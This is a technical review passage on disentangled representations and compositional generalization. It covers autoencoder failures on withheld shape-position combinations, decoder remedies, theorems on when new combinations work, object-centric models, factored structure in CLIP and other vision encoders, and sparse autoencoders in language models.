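When an autoencoder fails to draw a square on the right, either the encoder or the decoder could be at fault. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues examined the codes to find out which. They used the task from their 2021 study, in which a model redraws one image with a factor taken from another, and also had the model reconstruct both input images. Most models were fairly well disentangled, and the ones they examined closely typically had DCI-based alignment scores above 0.95.

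| Image set | Combinations withheld from training | Same pixels? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares in the right half | Yes | Failure |
| 3DShapes | Oblong objects in half of the colours | Yes | Failure |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the vertical range | Yes | Failure |
| 3DShapes | Warm floor colours with cold wall colours | No | Success |
| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | No | Success |

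In the failed tests, the errors began in the encoder. On dSprites and 3DShapes, the codes for the withheld images shifted until they overlapped with codes for training images. On MPI3D the shift was smaller, but the codes varied more than those for training images. The models usually got the position or colour right and the shape wrong, for example drawing an ellipse instead of a square. This kind of error is hard to repair later, because a readout cannot reliably tell a square from an ellipse if both have the same codes.

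Two further experiments ruled out the decoder as the cause. In one, Montero and colleagues trained encoders with labels to output the true factor values, so the target codes were perfectly separated. In the other, they trained a complete model on all combinations, froze its decoder, and retrained only the encoder on data without the withheld combinations. In both experiments, the encoders assigned the wrong codes to the new combinations.

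The successes cannot be due only to easier tests. On 3DShapes, the successful floor and wall test withheld roughly a sixteenth of the images, while the failed test on oblong objects withheld an eighth. But on MPI3D, the successful test withheld at least a ninth and the failed one about an eighth. The successful MPI3D test also involved shape, so shape does not always cause errors. It did when combined with a factor that affected the same pixels.

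Another possible explanation is that shape takes a few unrelated values, while ordinary codes are continuous. Montero and colleagues tested this with CascadeVAE, which learns both discrete and continuous codes, but it also failed on dSprites. Commutative LieGroupVAE, which learns how transformations of the image combine, succeeded on floor and wall colour but failed on the interacting factors of 3DShapes.

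High disentanglement on the training combinations thus occurred with both success and failure on new combinations, so a score computed only on the training combinations is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones. The score also does not distinguish factors that share pixels from factors that do not.

In *On a Built-in Conflict between Deep Learning and Systematic Generalization*, Li (2022) proposes that networks fall back on familiar combinations because they tend to reuse a boundary learned for one factor when predicting another. This reuse would leave few inputs for which a network predicts a new combination. Li trained several kinds of network to predict two labels and varied how many layers the two predictions shared. Accuracy on unseen pairs of labels generally fell as the number of shared layers increased. This agrees with the gains from separate sub-networks reported in the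 last section.

### Circles in the middle, squares in the middle

Some earlier results were more encouraging. Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, introduced a decoder that copies the code vector to every pixel and appends the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The same small network then computes each pixel's value. It can draw an object by comparing the pixel's coordinates with the object's position in the code, so it does not have to learn each location separately. Watters and colleagues reported better disentanglement and better generalization to regions withheld from training.

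Montero and colleagues reproduced this success with images of a single circle. When they withheld all circles near the centre, the encoder still gave those circles the right codes. They then varied the shape between a triangle and a square and withheld only the squares near the centre. This time the encoder gave the withheld images the wrong codes, and the model failed to reconstruct them.

The failed test withheld a smaller share of the images than the circle test, about 4.5% compared with 9% if positions were evenly spread. The results may differ because the circle training set had nothing in the centre, while every central object in the two-shape training set was a triangle. An encoder trained on the two shapes could therefore learn to treat a central position as evidence for a triangle.

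A circle's horizontal and vertical positions also affect the same pixels, so the success with circles shows that a model can handle some interacting factors if its architecture suits the way they combine. The Spatial Broadcast Decoder's architecture suits combining horizontal and vertical position, but not combining position with shape.

### A decoder that receives perfect coordinates

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied the decoder alone in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and draws a blurred spot at that position in an $N \times N$-pixel image. They withheld a square region in the centre or in a corner from training, but the training images still covered every value of $x$ and every value of $y$.

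They encoded $x$ and $y$ in separate input units, so the decoder started from perfectly separated codes. In some experiments, each coordinate had a single unit whose activity rose with the coordinate's value. In others, each coordinate had many units, each assigned to a different value, and only those assigned to values near the coordinate's were active. The convolutional decoders failed in most of the withheld region with either encoding. They could produce a spot near the edge of the region, where it overlapped with training images, but further inside they produced several spots instead of one. Networks without convolutions behaved similarly.

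The two-by-two table helps explain why this task is hard. The brightness of the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(u-x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(v-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the spot. The first term alone would draw a vertical stripe and the second a horizontal stripe. Their product is bright only where the stripes cross, whereas a sum would be bright along both stripes.

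Liang and colleagues found that the failing network produced something close to a sum. For a withheld position, its output was approximately

$$D(x,y)\approx D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y),$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the encoded training inputs. The network was overlaying training images with the right $x$ on training images with the right $y$. The similarities between its images followed the same pattern, since two images tended to be similar if they shared either coordinate.

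They also measured how the separation changed from layer to layer. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a layer's activity changes with small changes in $x$ and $y$, and let $g=J^\top J$. Their measure is

$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}.$$

The measure equals 1 if changes in $x$ and $y$ move the activity in perpendicular directions. It is always at least one half, because $|g_{xy}|$ is at most half the denominator. The measure declined gradually through the layers, and the representation was especially distorted in the withheld region. A correctly drawn round spot away from the edges would score 1 by symmetry, so the task does not require this loss of separation.

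### Two remedies for the failing decoder

In their first remedy, Liang and colleagues change the network so that it assigns an image-sized matrix to each value of $x$ and each value of $y$, for $2N$ matrices in all. During training, one penalty encourages each matrix to have low rank, meaning that it combines only a few simple row and column patterns. A second penalty discourages those patterns from varying much along their length. The matrices then develop stripes, and the network can draw spots even in a withheld corner.

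With the matrices but neither penalty, the network had the lowest error on training positions but the highest on withheld ones. Adding only the rank penalty lowered the error on withheld positions slightly. Adding only the variance penalty lowered it much more but raised the error on training positions. Using both penalties gave the lowest error on withheld positions and kept the error on training positions low.

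The second remedy changes the training data. Liang and colleagues added images of single stripes, each showing one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross, the sum of two stripes, at a new position. After they added a few images of spots from outside the withheld region, the network learned to keep only the point where the stripes intersect. Its early layers responded to stripes and its later layers to spots.

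Adding stripes to the training data greatly reduced the number of examples the network needed. When the network trained only on spots, the number needed to place 90% of its images correctly grew roughly as $N^3$, where $N$ is the image width. When it trained on both, about $2N$ stripes and $7N$ spots were enough. Doubling the image width therefore doubles the number of examples needed with stripes, but multiplies it by roughly eight without them.

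Both remedies bring the separated factors into the space of the image before the network combines them. This may also explain why the Spatial Broadcast Decoder, which provides coordinates at every pixel, worked with circles. But a data set like dSprites has no natural equivalent of the stripes used in this task, because one cannot draw a shape and its position separately. Liang and colleagues do not claim that their remedies work for every kind of interaction, and they have not yet tested them on standard image sets.

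### When new combinations are guaranteed to work

The examples so far suggest that a model needs the right rule for combining factors and enough data to learn each part. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that the process that generates the data has the form

$$f(z)=C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\dots,\varphi_K(z_K)\big).$$

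Each function $\varphi_k$ turns one component into an intermediate result, and $C$ combines the results. In the main example, each component is a sprite, a small figure with its own position, shape, size and colour. The $\varphi$ functions draw the sprites separately, and $C$ lays one drawing over the other.

The theorem has three main conditions:

1. The model uses the correct combining function $C$, though it can learn the $\varphi$ functions from data.
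2. Every value of each component that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training.
3. For each value of a component, the training examples vary enough in the other components to reveal everything that this component contributes.

The third condition matters when one sprite can hide another. If the front sprite always covers the same part of the back sprite, even unlimited training data won't show the covered part. Under a few technical assumptions, any model that meets these conditions and fits the training distribution perfectly is also correct on the new combinations.

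To test this, Wiedemer and colleagues compared a model with the right $C$ to a single network with about the same number of parameters. Both received the true properties of the two sprites and had to draw the image. In the restricted training set, one sprite stayed at a base setting while the other varied, much like the three known cells of the two-by-two table. The front sprite had two base settings so that all of the back sprite was visible at least once. The table gives the $R^2$ of the drawings, where 1 is perfect and negative means worse than always predicting the average.

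| Training set | Model | $R^2$, familiar combinations | $R^2$, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Random combinations | Model with the right $C$ | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| One sprite at a base setting | Single network | 0.948 | -0.500 |
| One sprite at a base setting | Model with the right $C$ | 0.957 | 0.951 |

Both models had the same perfectly separated inputs and did well on familiar combinations. Only the difference in network structure explains why one could also draw new combinations.

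Wiedemer and colleagues then violated the conditions one at a time. When some horizontal positions of a sprite never appeared in training, the model failed at exactly those positions. When the two sprites always had similar properties, so that part of the back sprite stayed hidden, $R^2$ over all combinations fell to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary, since a version with a transparency channel reached 0.979 even though no training set can satisfy the third condition for it.

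The theorem does not solve the problem of squares on the right. Its components in this experiment are whole sprites, so Condition 2 requires each sprite to appear with every combination of its own properties. To treat shape and position as two components, the designer would have to give the model a function $C$ that places a shape at a position. This requirement makes Condition 1 demanding. Any process can be written in the required form by putting the whole process into $C$, so the theorem is useful only if the designer knows something about how the parts combine.

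### What a readout can learn from separated codes

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) study kernel models that don't have the right rule built in. The features in these models stay fixed, and training changes only a linear readout. Such models approximate very wide neural networks under some conditions. Each input has separate components with a few possible values each, and the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many component values they share.

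For two components, the model's output on a training example is

$$f(z)=f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2).$$

The last term lets the model memorize the interaction in any training pair. This term has no learned value for a new pair, so only $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$ remains. With more than two components, the sum for a new combination can also include values learned for smaller combinations that occurred in training.

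This determines which tasks such a model can solve. One solvable task is to add the numbers that two symbols stand for. An unsolvable one is to infer whether two items belong to the same group from other pairs. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the correct output is 1 for a pair from the same group and 0 otherwise. Any sum of one term per item satisfies

$$f(A,B)+f(D,E)=f(A,E)+f(D,B),$$

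but the correct outputs add up to 2 on the left and 0 on the right. If all four pairs are new, the model must get at least one wrong.

Even on solvable tasks, the model may not find the right sum. Training spreads the weights over all available features, so part of what belongs in $f_1$ and $f_2$ ends up in the memorized term $f_{12}$ and is missing for new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In their addition task, the training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a set of $p$ symbols, and the values average zero. The prediction for a new pair is then the correct sum multiplied by

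$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S},$$

where $S$ is the share of the representation devoted to each single component. The remaining share, $1-2S$, represents the pair as a whole. The formula gives these values of $m$:

| Symbols in the special set | $S=0.5$ | $S=0.4$ | $S=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

If the correct sum is 6, a model with $S=0.4$ and one special symbol predicts 4. Training on more pairs reduces the error, and the error disappears if the representation does not encode pairs. But a model with that kind of representation could not learn tasks that require interactions.

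The other problem is a shortcut in the training data. In one task, the correct answer is the category, 1 or 2, of one of two features, and the context determines which feature. Lippl and Stachenfeld withheld every example in which the first feature is in category 2 and the second in category 1. Answering 1 in the first context and 2 in the second is then right for two thirds of the training examples but wrong for all the withheld ones. Depending on the network's depth and nonlinearity, the kernel models got either all or none of the withheld examples right.

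Ordinary networks trained on pictures of digits and everyday objects had both problems. Their predicted sums were too small, and the error shrank with more training combinations or when the two pictures were further apart. The networks did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small design choices could explain why studies of disentanglement disagree.

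Their theory depends on similarities between inputs, so it makes the same predictions for separated and rotated codes. It treats any two different values of a component as equally dissimilar, which suits shapes better than positions, and it does not cover networks that learn new features during training.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* is a recent attempt to go beyond such models. Its network stores an object as a sum of products, each linking a role such as "shape" to a value such as "square". Because the role vectors are perpendicular, multiplying the sum by the vector for "shape" returns only the shape. A single layer of this kind generalized better to new combinations than ordinary attention or a residual network. However, the network received the factors directly instead of images. The test also combined the factors linearly, for example by adding an object's size and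 position. A sum has no interaction term in the two-by-two table, so this test was easier than drawing a shape in a new place.

### Objects in separate slots

Objects usually interact less than the properties of a single object do, because objects mostly occupy different pixels. Object-centric models use this by giving each object its own vector, called a slot. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that some object-centric autoencoders generalize to new combinations of objects. The proof requires the decoder to have a suitable structure and the encoder to be consistent with the decoder. The consistency requirement addresses the fault in the 2022 experiments, where encoders gave new combinations the wrong codes.

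New combinations of properties within one object are a harder test, because each slot still has to represent the object's shape, size and material. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, report that object-centric models can also succeed here, with an important limitation. According to a later summary, the successful models were trained on every combination of properties for all but one object, and only some of that object's combinations were left out.

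In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with questions about rendered scenes. They started from DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two widely used pretrained image encoders that return a vector for each of about 200 image patches. They then trained object-centric versions that compress these vectors into seven slots. A Transformer with two or five layers answered the questions from either the patch vectors or the slots.

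In the image set CLEVRTex, an object has one of 192 combinations of shape, size and material. Kapl and colleagues reserved 20% of the combinations for testing and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of them, always with 40,000 images. The table gives the percentage accuracy on questions about scenes with new combinations.

| Readout | Representation | Trained on 80% | Trained on 40% | Trained on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
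| Two layers | DINOv2 patches | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Two layers | Slots | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Five layers | DINOv2 patches | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Five layers | Slots | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

On one image set, slots did clearly better than patches with the small readout. With the large readout, patches did better when the training set was most varied, and the two were nearly equal when it was least varied. On the other two image sets, slots led by at most 1.6 points with the small readout. With the large readout and the fewest combinations, slots led by at most 0.4 points on any of the three sets.

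Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric representations are superior in harder settings. Their results support this mainly when the readout is small, computation is limited or training images are few. On Super-CLEVR, for example, patch representations overtook object-centric ones in the most varied setting, but only with about 1.5 times as much computation. The variety of the training data also mattered more than its amount. Nearly all models trained on about 16,000 images with the most combinations did at least as well as models trained on 40,000 images with half as many combinations.

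Kapl and colleagues also trained readouts on the true properties of every object. In CLEVRTex, these readouts were nearly perfect on new combinations after training on 80% of combinations. After training on 20%, they struggled to reach 80% accuracy, even though no encoder was involved.

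## Factored structure in large pretrained models

Most of the encoders described so far were small networks trained on a single image set. Many current vision systems instead start from an encoder pretrained on a huge collection of images. It turns each image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more. Pretraining does not tie each number to a single factor, so MIG and DCI can be low even if the factors are easy to tell apart. Recent studies therefore look for factors along arbitrary directions of the embedding. They find that encoders with more factored structure tend to do better on new combinations of factors, but they have not shown that the structure is the cause.

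### Sums of vectors instead of single codes

OpenAI's CLIP shows why single codes mean little in such models. Its image and text encoders are trained together so that an image's embedding $v$ has a large inner product with the embedding $t$ of its own caption and a small one with those of other captions. Rotating all the embeddings by the same matrix $R$ leaves these products unchanged, since $(Rv)^\top(Rt)=v^\top t$. The training objective therefore cannot favour embeddings with one factor per code over a rotated version of them.

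Linear factorization drops the requirement that each factor have its own code. An embedding $e$ is linearly factored if it is a sum of one vector per factor value,

$$e(z_1,\dots,z_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k(z_k).$$

The factors are also orthogonal if changing one factor always moves the embedding at right angles to the direction it moves when another factor changes. The vectors for two values of the same factor, such as red and blue, can be at any angle to each other.

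For example, let the vectors be $(1,1)$ for red, $(-1,-1)$ for blue, $(1,-1)$ for square and $(-1,1)$ for circle. The sums are:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Blue | (0, -2) | (-2, 0) |

Changing red to blue subtracts $(2,2)$ from the embedding whatever the shape, and changing square to circle adds $(-2,2)$ whatever the colour. These two directions are perpendicular, so the embedding is perfectly factored. A linear readout can recover the colour from the sum of the two codes and the shape from their difference. But each code matters equally for both factors, so the disentanglement and completeness parts of DCI are both 0. This is equivalent to the 45-degree rotation in the first section.

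Perfect modularity implies orthogonal linear factorization. If every code depends on at most one factor, one can group the codes by factor and write the embedding as a sum of perpendicular parts. An embedding with a low DCI score can still have this factorization.

A factored embedding is not necessarily useful, either. If an encoder stores colour and discards shape, its embeddings are perfectly factored, with a zero vector for every shape, but no readout can identify an object's shape from them.

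### Why stable generalization implies factored embeddings

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approach the question from the other end. They assume that a model already handles new combinations and ask what its embeddings must then look like. They consider a fixed encoder with linear readouts and set three conditions:

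1. Divisibility: the readouts can express every combination of factor values.
2. Transferability: after training on any valid set of combinations, the readouts classify all combinations correctly.
3. Stability: readouts trained on different valid sets give every image the same probabilities.

The theorem covers factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the standard logistic loss. If all three conditions hold, the embeddings must be linearly factored and the factors orthogonal. There are two alternative rules for which training sets are valid. Under the first, a valid set contains any $2^{K-1}+1$ of the $2^K$ combinations, the smallest number that guarantees both values of every factor appear. Under the second, it contains one central combination plus $K$ others that each change a single factor.

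With two factors, any set of three of the four combinations satisfies both rules. Here $e_{10}$ is the embedding with $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern.

1. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which crosses the shortest line between the two classes at right angles. Let $m$ be the vector along this line for factor 1. By stability, $m$ is the same for all four training sets.
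2. Leave out $e_{11}$. Then $e_{10}$ is the only example with $z_1=1$, so it lies exactly $m$ away from some point on the segment between $e_{00}$ and $e_{01}$. Leaving out $e_{10}$ shows the same for $e_{11}$, and leaving out $e_{00}$ or $e_{01}$ gives the same relation in reverse. The segment from $e_{10}$ to $e_{11}$ is therefore a copy of the segment from $e_{00}$ to $e_{01}$, shifted by $m$.
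3. If the ends of the copy were swapped, the two values of factor 2 would lie at opposite corners, and no straight boundary could separate them. So $e_{10}=e_{00}+m$ and $e_{11}=e_{01}+m$.
4. The point on the first segment closest to $e_{10}$ is thus $e_{00}$, and the point closest to $e_{11}$ is $e_{01}$. Both can be true only if $m$ is perpendicular to the segment.

The four embeddings form a rectangle, which is exactly what orthogonal linear factorization means for two binary factors.

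Stability is the strongest of the three conditions, and the conclusion depends on it. Suppose the four embeddings are $e_{00}=(0,0)$, $e_{10}=(1,0)$, $e_{01}=(0,1)$ and $e_{11}=(1.2,1.1)$. The widest-margin readouts trained on any three of these points classify the fourth correctly for both factors. But the points do not form a parallelogram, so the embedding is not linearly factored. Uselis and colleagues give similar examples, where linear readouts classify every combination correctly even though the embeddings' factorization score (explained below) is as low as 0.32. Accuracy on new combinations therefore does not by itself require factored embeddings, despite the paper's title. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and suggest relaxing it in future work.

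A necessary condition does not guarantee success, but Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for the same binary setting, so orthogonal factorization is sufficient there too. However, the embeddings of all combinations must be factored, including those withheld from training. In the 2022 experiments by Montero and colleagues, the encoders separated the factors well on familiar combinations but gave new ones the wrong codes. The sufficiency result assumes an encoder that already represents new combinations correctly. It also covers only exact factorization, whereas real encoders are factored to some degree.

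### Partly factored vision encoders

To measure that degree, Uselis and colleagues average the embeddings of all images that share a factor value, which gives one vector per value. For each image, they add up the vectors for its factor values, then compute the $R^2$ between these sums and the actual embeddings. Before computing the $R^2$, they keep only the directions that linear readouts of the factors use and rescale these to equal variance. Without rescaling, one dominant factor can inflate the score. In one of their examples, an embedding with no information about the second factor has an $R^2$ of 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

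The paper lists 28 pretrained encoders with 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Most are versions of CLIP or similar models trained on images with captions, and eight are DINO models, which learn from images alone. The image sets were MPI3D, dSprites with added colours, and PUG-Animal, which shows rendered animals against different backgrounds.

| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained encoder | Required by the theorem |
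|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of the factored sums | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 | 1 |
| Average absolute cosine between directions of different factors | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |

Pretrained encoders are thus more factored than an untrained one but far from the ideal. They come closer to orthogonality, though random directions in 768 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. A single factor often occupied only a few directions. In one CLIP model, one direction captured 95% of the variation between the six sizes in dSprites, while the ten vertical positions in MPI3D took four. A score that rewards one code per factor would penalise the encoding of the MPI3D positions even if the axes lined up with these directions.

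Uselis and colleagues then trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three image sets, encoders with a higher $R^2$ tended to have more accurate readouts. The trend appears in scatter plots and holds for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattens on dSprites and MPI3D where most readouts are nearly perfect.

The test's difficulty depends on the image set. A random tenth of dSprites or MPI3D almost certainly contains every pair of factor values, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. PUG-Animal has 4,352 animal-background pairs with nine images each, so a random tenth misses about 39% of the pairs. The trend on PUG-Animal is better evidence about new combinations. But even there, the combinations were new only to the readout, and the test does not control what the encoder saw in pretraining.

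Another explanation for the trend is that better encoders produce cleaner embeddings. Irrelevant variation and interactions between factors both lower $R^2$, because the factor values do not explain them, and both can also make a readout less accurate. The encoders also differ in size, training data and embedding length, each of which could affect both measures.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found a similar correlation with a different measure. It fine-tuned several kinds of vision transformer on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours, then looked for separate linear subspaces for shape and colour. It scored each model by how reliably interventions on these subspaces changed the model's behaviour as intended. Models with better-separated subspaces generalized better. Since the subspaces can point in any direction, this too is evidence for factored structure more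 than for one code per factor.

### CLIP models and unlikely objects

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, tried to find combinations that the encoders themselves had never seen. They paired 140 attributes with 1,000 objects and used an image generator to draw the results. After people removed the faulty pictures, Abbasi and colleagues dropped every pair whose two words occurred together in a caption in any of four public training collections. They also removed pictures that closely resembled training images. About 60,000 pictures remained, showing more than 20,000 pairs. They could not check OpenAI's training data, which are private.

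CLIP models classified each picture by comparing it with captions for all the attribute-object pairs. Accuracy ranged from 45.8% to 70.9% across the 87 models in the detailed results. In scatter plots, models with higher accuracy tended to score higher on BetaVAE, DCI and a measure called explicitness, with attribute and object as the two factors. The text embeddings were more disentangled than the image embeddings.

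Abbasi and colleagues measured explicitness, which here means informativeness, with a logistic regression on the same pictures they used to measure accuracy, so the score and the outcome overlap. They found the same pattern with scores computed on 3DShapes and a set of animated characters. That result is less circular because the scores come from different images, but more capable models could still have both higher scores and higher accuracy.

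Abbasi and colleagues compared eight models. For each factor in 3DShapes, they identified the 100 most important codes, then counted how many of these codes the factors shared. For two images that differed only in object colour, they also counted how many codes they had to swap before the model matched one image with the caption for the other's colour. ViT-L/14, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are vision transformers, and RN50 is a convolutional network.

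| Training data | Image encoder | Accuracy on unlikely pairs | Codes in common | Codes swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION | ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 5 | 60 |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 49.2% | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| CC | RN50 | 26.6% | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC | RN50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

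Abbasi and colleagues conclude that more accurate models have fewer codes in common and need fewer swaps. The rank correlations with accuracy are -0.74 for codes in common and -0.36 for swaps, and with eight models the first is only just significant at the 5% level. Much of the association comes from the two convolutional networks, which are the least accurate models. Among the six transformers, the correlations are -0.37 for codes in common and +0.54 for swaps, so the more accurate transformers tended to need more swaps. Within each training collection, the three transformers follow the claimed order on both measures. Between collections, the swap result reverses because every LAION model was more accurate than every OpenAI model and needed more swaps.

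Abbasi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why CLIP's image embeddings would be disentangled. Language is already made of separate words, and they argue that CLIP's training passes this separation on to the image embeddings by increasing their mutual information with the text embeddings. However, rotating the image embeddings does not change the mutual information, so maximising it cannot by itself favour disentangled embeddings.

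### Training data as a rival explanation

The training data alone can change accuracy a great deal. These are four of the 87 models, all with the same image encoder, ViT-L/14:

| Training data | Accuracy on unlikely pairs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 50.3% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 54.7% |
| LAION-400M | 60.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered for matching captions | 63.6% |

Filtering CommonPool removed about 7 billion images but improved accuracy by almost 9 points. Better data may also make embeddings more factored. Factorization could then be how better data improve accuracy, or it could equally be a side effect. A correlation between factorization and accuracy across finished models is not enough to tell which.

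Two other studies also suggest that compositional generalization depends on the training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* selected images with object combinations absent from the pretraining data, and found that pretraining frequencies accurately predicted CLIP's performance on them without any disentanglement score. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* trained CLIP models on purpose-built datasets and found that a diverse mixture of domains was essential for compositional generalization. The second finding is stronger causal evidence because the researchers chose what each model was trained on.

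*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, the 2025 study of more than 5,000 vision models discussed earlier, fixed both the number of training images and the number of factor combinations in them. It varied only a similarity index $c$, the smallest number of labelled factor values that a test image may share with its nearest training image. If the labelled factors are shape, size and colour, a training set at $c=1$ might contain no small cubes, blue cubes or small blue objects.

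| Similarity index | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | Familiar combinations | Almost every model perfect |
| From 2 to all but one | New combinations of familiar pairs | Mostly better with a higher index |
| 1 | Combinations with new pairs | Clearly lower accuracy |
| 0 | New factor values | No model succeeded |

The amount and variety of the training data were the same throughout, so neither can explain the drop. The networks tested included some that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned.

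The study did not compute a disentanglement score, so it reports no correlation. It treats success at $c=1$ as a test of disentanglement, arguing that a model that entangles two factors cannot handle a pair it has never seen. That holds for a model with an unrelated code for every pair, but not for the red and blue shapes above, where both codes mix colour with shape and a linear readout trained on three of the combinations still gets the fourth right. Failure at $c=1$ therefore suggests that the model lacks a rule for combining the factors, but success does not show that each factor has its own code.

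Its accuracies are also hard to compare with those of Uselis and colleagues, because it counts an image as correct only if the model gets every labelled factor right, whereas they average accuracy across factors. If a model recognises each of six factors 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its average accuracy is 90%, but it gets all six right for 53% of images.

### Composition inside small language models

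In a sentence, the parts combine through grammar, and simple addition may not be the right rule. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, therefore allow any learned rule. Their homomorphism error is

$$\mathrm{HE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \Phi(a\circ b)-\Phi(a)\star\Phi(b)\rVert^2\,\big],$$

where $\Phi$ returns the network's internal state for an expression, $a\circ b$ is the combined expression, and $\star$ is a small function trained to predict the state of the whole from the states of its parts. If $\star$ were addition, an error of zero would mean that the states are linearly factored.

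The experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on commands such as "jump twice", which the models had to turn into "jump jump". In most experiments, the training commands contained up to two actions and the test commands contained 5 to 12. These tests therefore measure generalization to longer commands as much as to new combinations.

The reported correlation comes from an experiment in which An and Du inserted 0 to 15 meaningless words into the training commands, with five random seeds per setting. As they added more words, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A quadratic curve fitted to error and accuracy has an $R^2$ of 0.73. But the inserted words could have affected error and accuracy separately, so the fit does not show that error would predict accuracy among models trained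 on the same data. Varying the depth from 1 to 10 layers changed neither quantity much.

The way An and Du compute the error for modifiers raises another problem. They define the state of "jump twice" as the average of the states for "jump" and "twice":

$$\Phi(\text{jump twice})=\tfrac12\big(\Phi(\text{jump})+\Phi(\text{twice})\big).$$

If $\star$ receives both states, it can average them and reach an error of zero, regardless of how the network represents the command. If it receives only the state for "jump", the error measures how well that state predicts the state for "twice". The paper describes both versions. A low error doesn't clearly show in either case that the network has learned the rule for "twice".

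An and Du also added the homomorphism error to the training loss as a penalty, which lowered the error and raised accuracy on the longer commands ($p=0.023$). This is the only experiment in this section that changes the internal structure directly. However, the raw squared distance also shrinks when the internal states get smaller, so the penalty may have helped by restraining the network's activations in general. An and Du note that how their measure behaves in large pretrained models is still an open question.

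### Sparse autoencoders

For large language models, researchers have no list of true factors against which to compute a DCI or MIG score. They often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ of the language model as

$$h\approx b+\sum_j f_j d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is a fixed direction and most of the strengths $f_j$ are zero for any given input. There are usually many more directions than the vector has dimensions. Ideally, each direction, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept. The usual scores reward accurate reconstruction with few active features. Like the independence penalties in variational autoencoders, these goals do not guarantee that the features match meaningful concepts.

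In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores predict usefulness. They trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of several designs and compared them on eight measures, including how well each could be used to remove an unwanted concept without damaging others. Autoencoders that did better on the usual scores did not reliably do better on practical measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features from general to specific, were slightly worse on the usual scores but clearly better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with autoencoder size.

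*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared readouts trained on features with readouts trained directly on the activations. The comparison covered conditions in which separate features ought to help: few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Feature-based readouts performed better on some of the 113 data sets, but adding them to the methods available did not consistently improve results over choosing from the ordinary methods alone.

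Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar result soon afterwards in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They trained readouts to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and a plain linear readout of the activations generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of request than readouts restricted to a few features. If a concept already lies along some direction of the activations, a linear readout can find it without a separate feature, just as it can undo a rotation. Features can still be useful for discovering which concepts a model represents, because that task has no labels to train a readout on.
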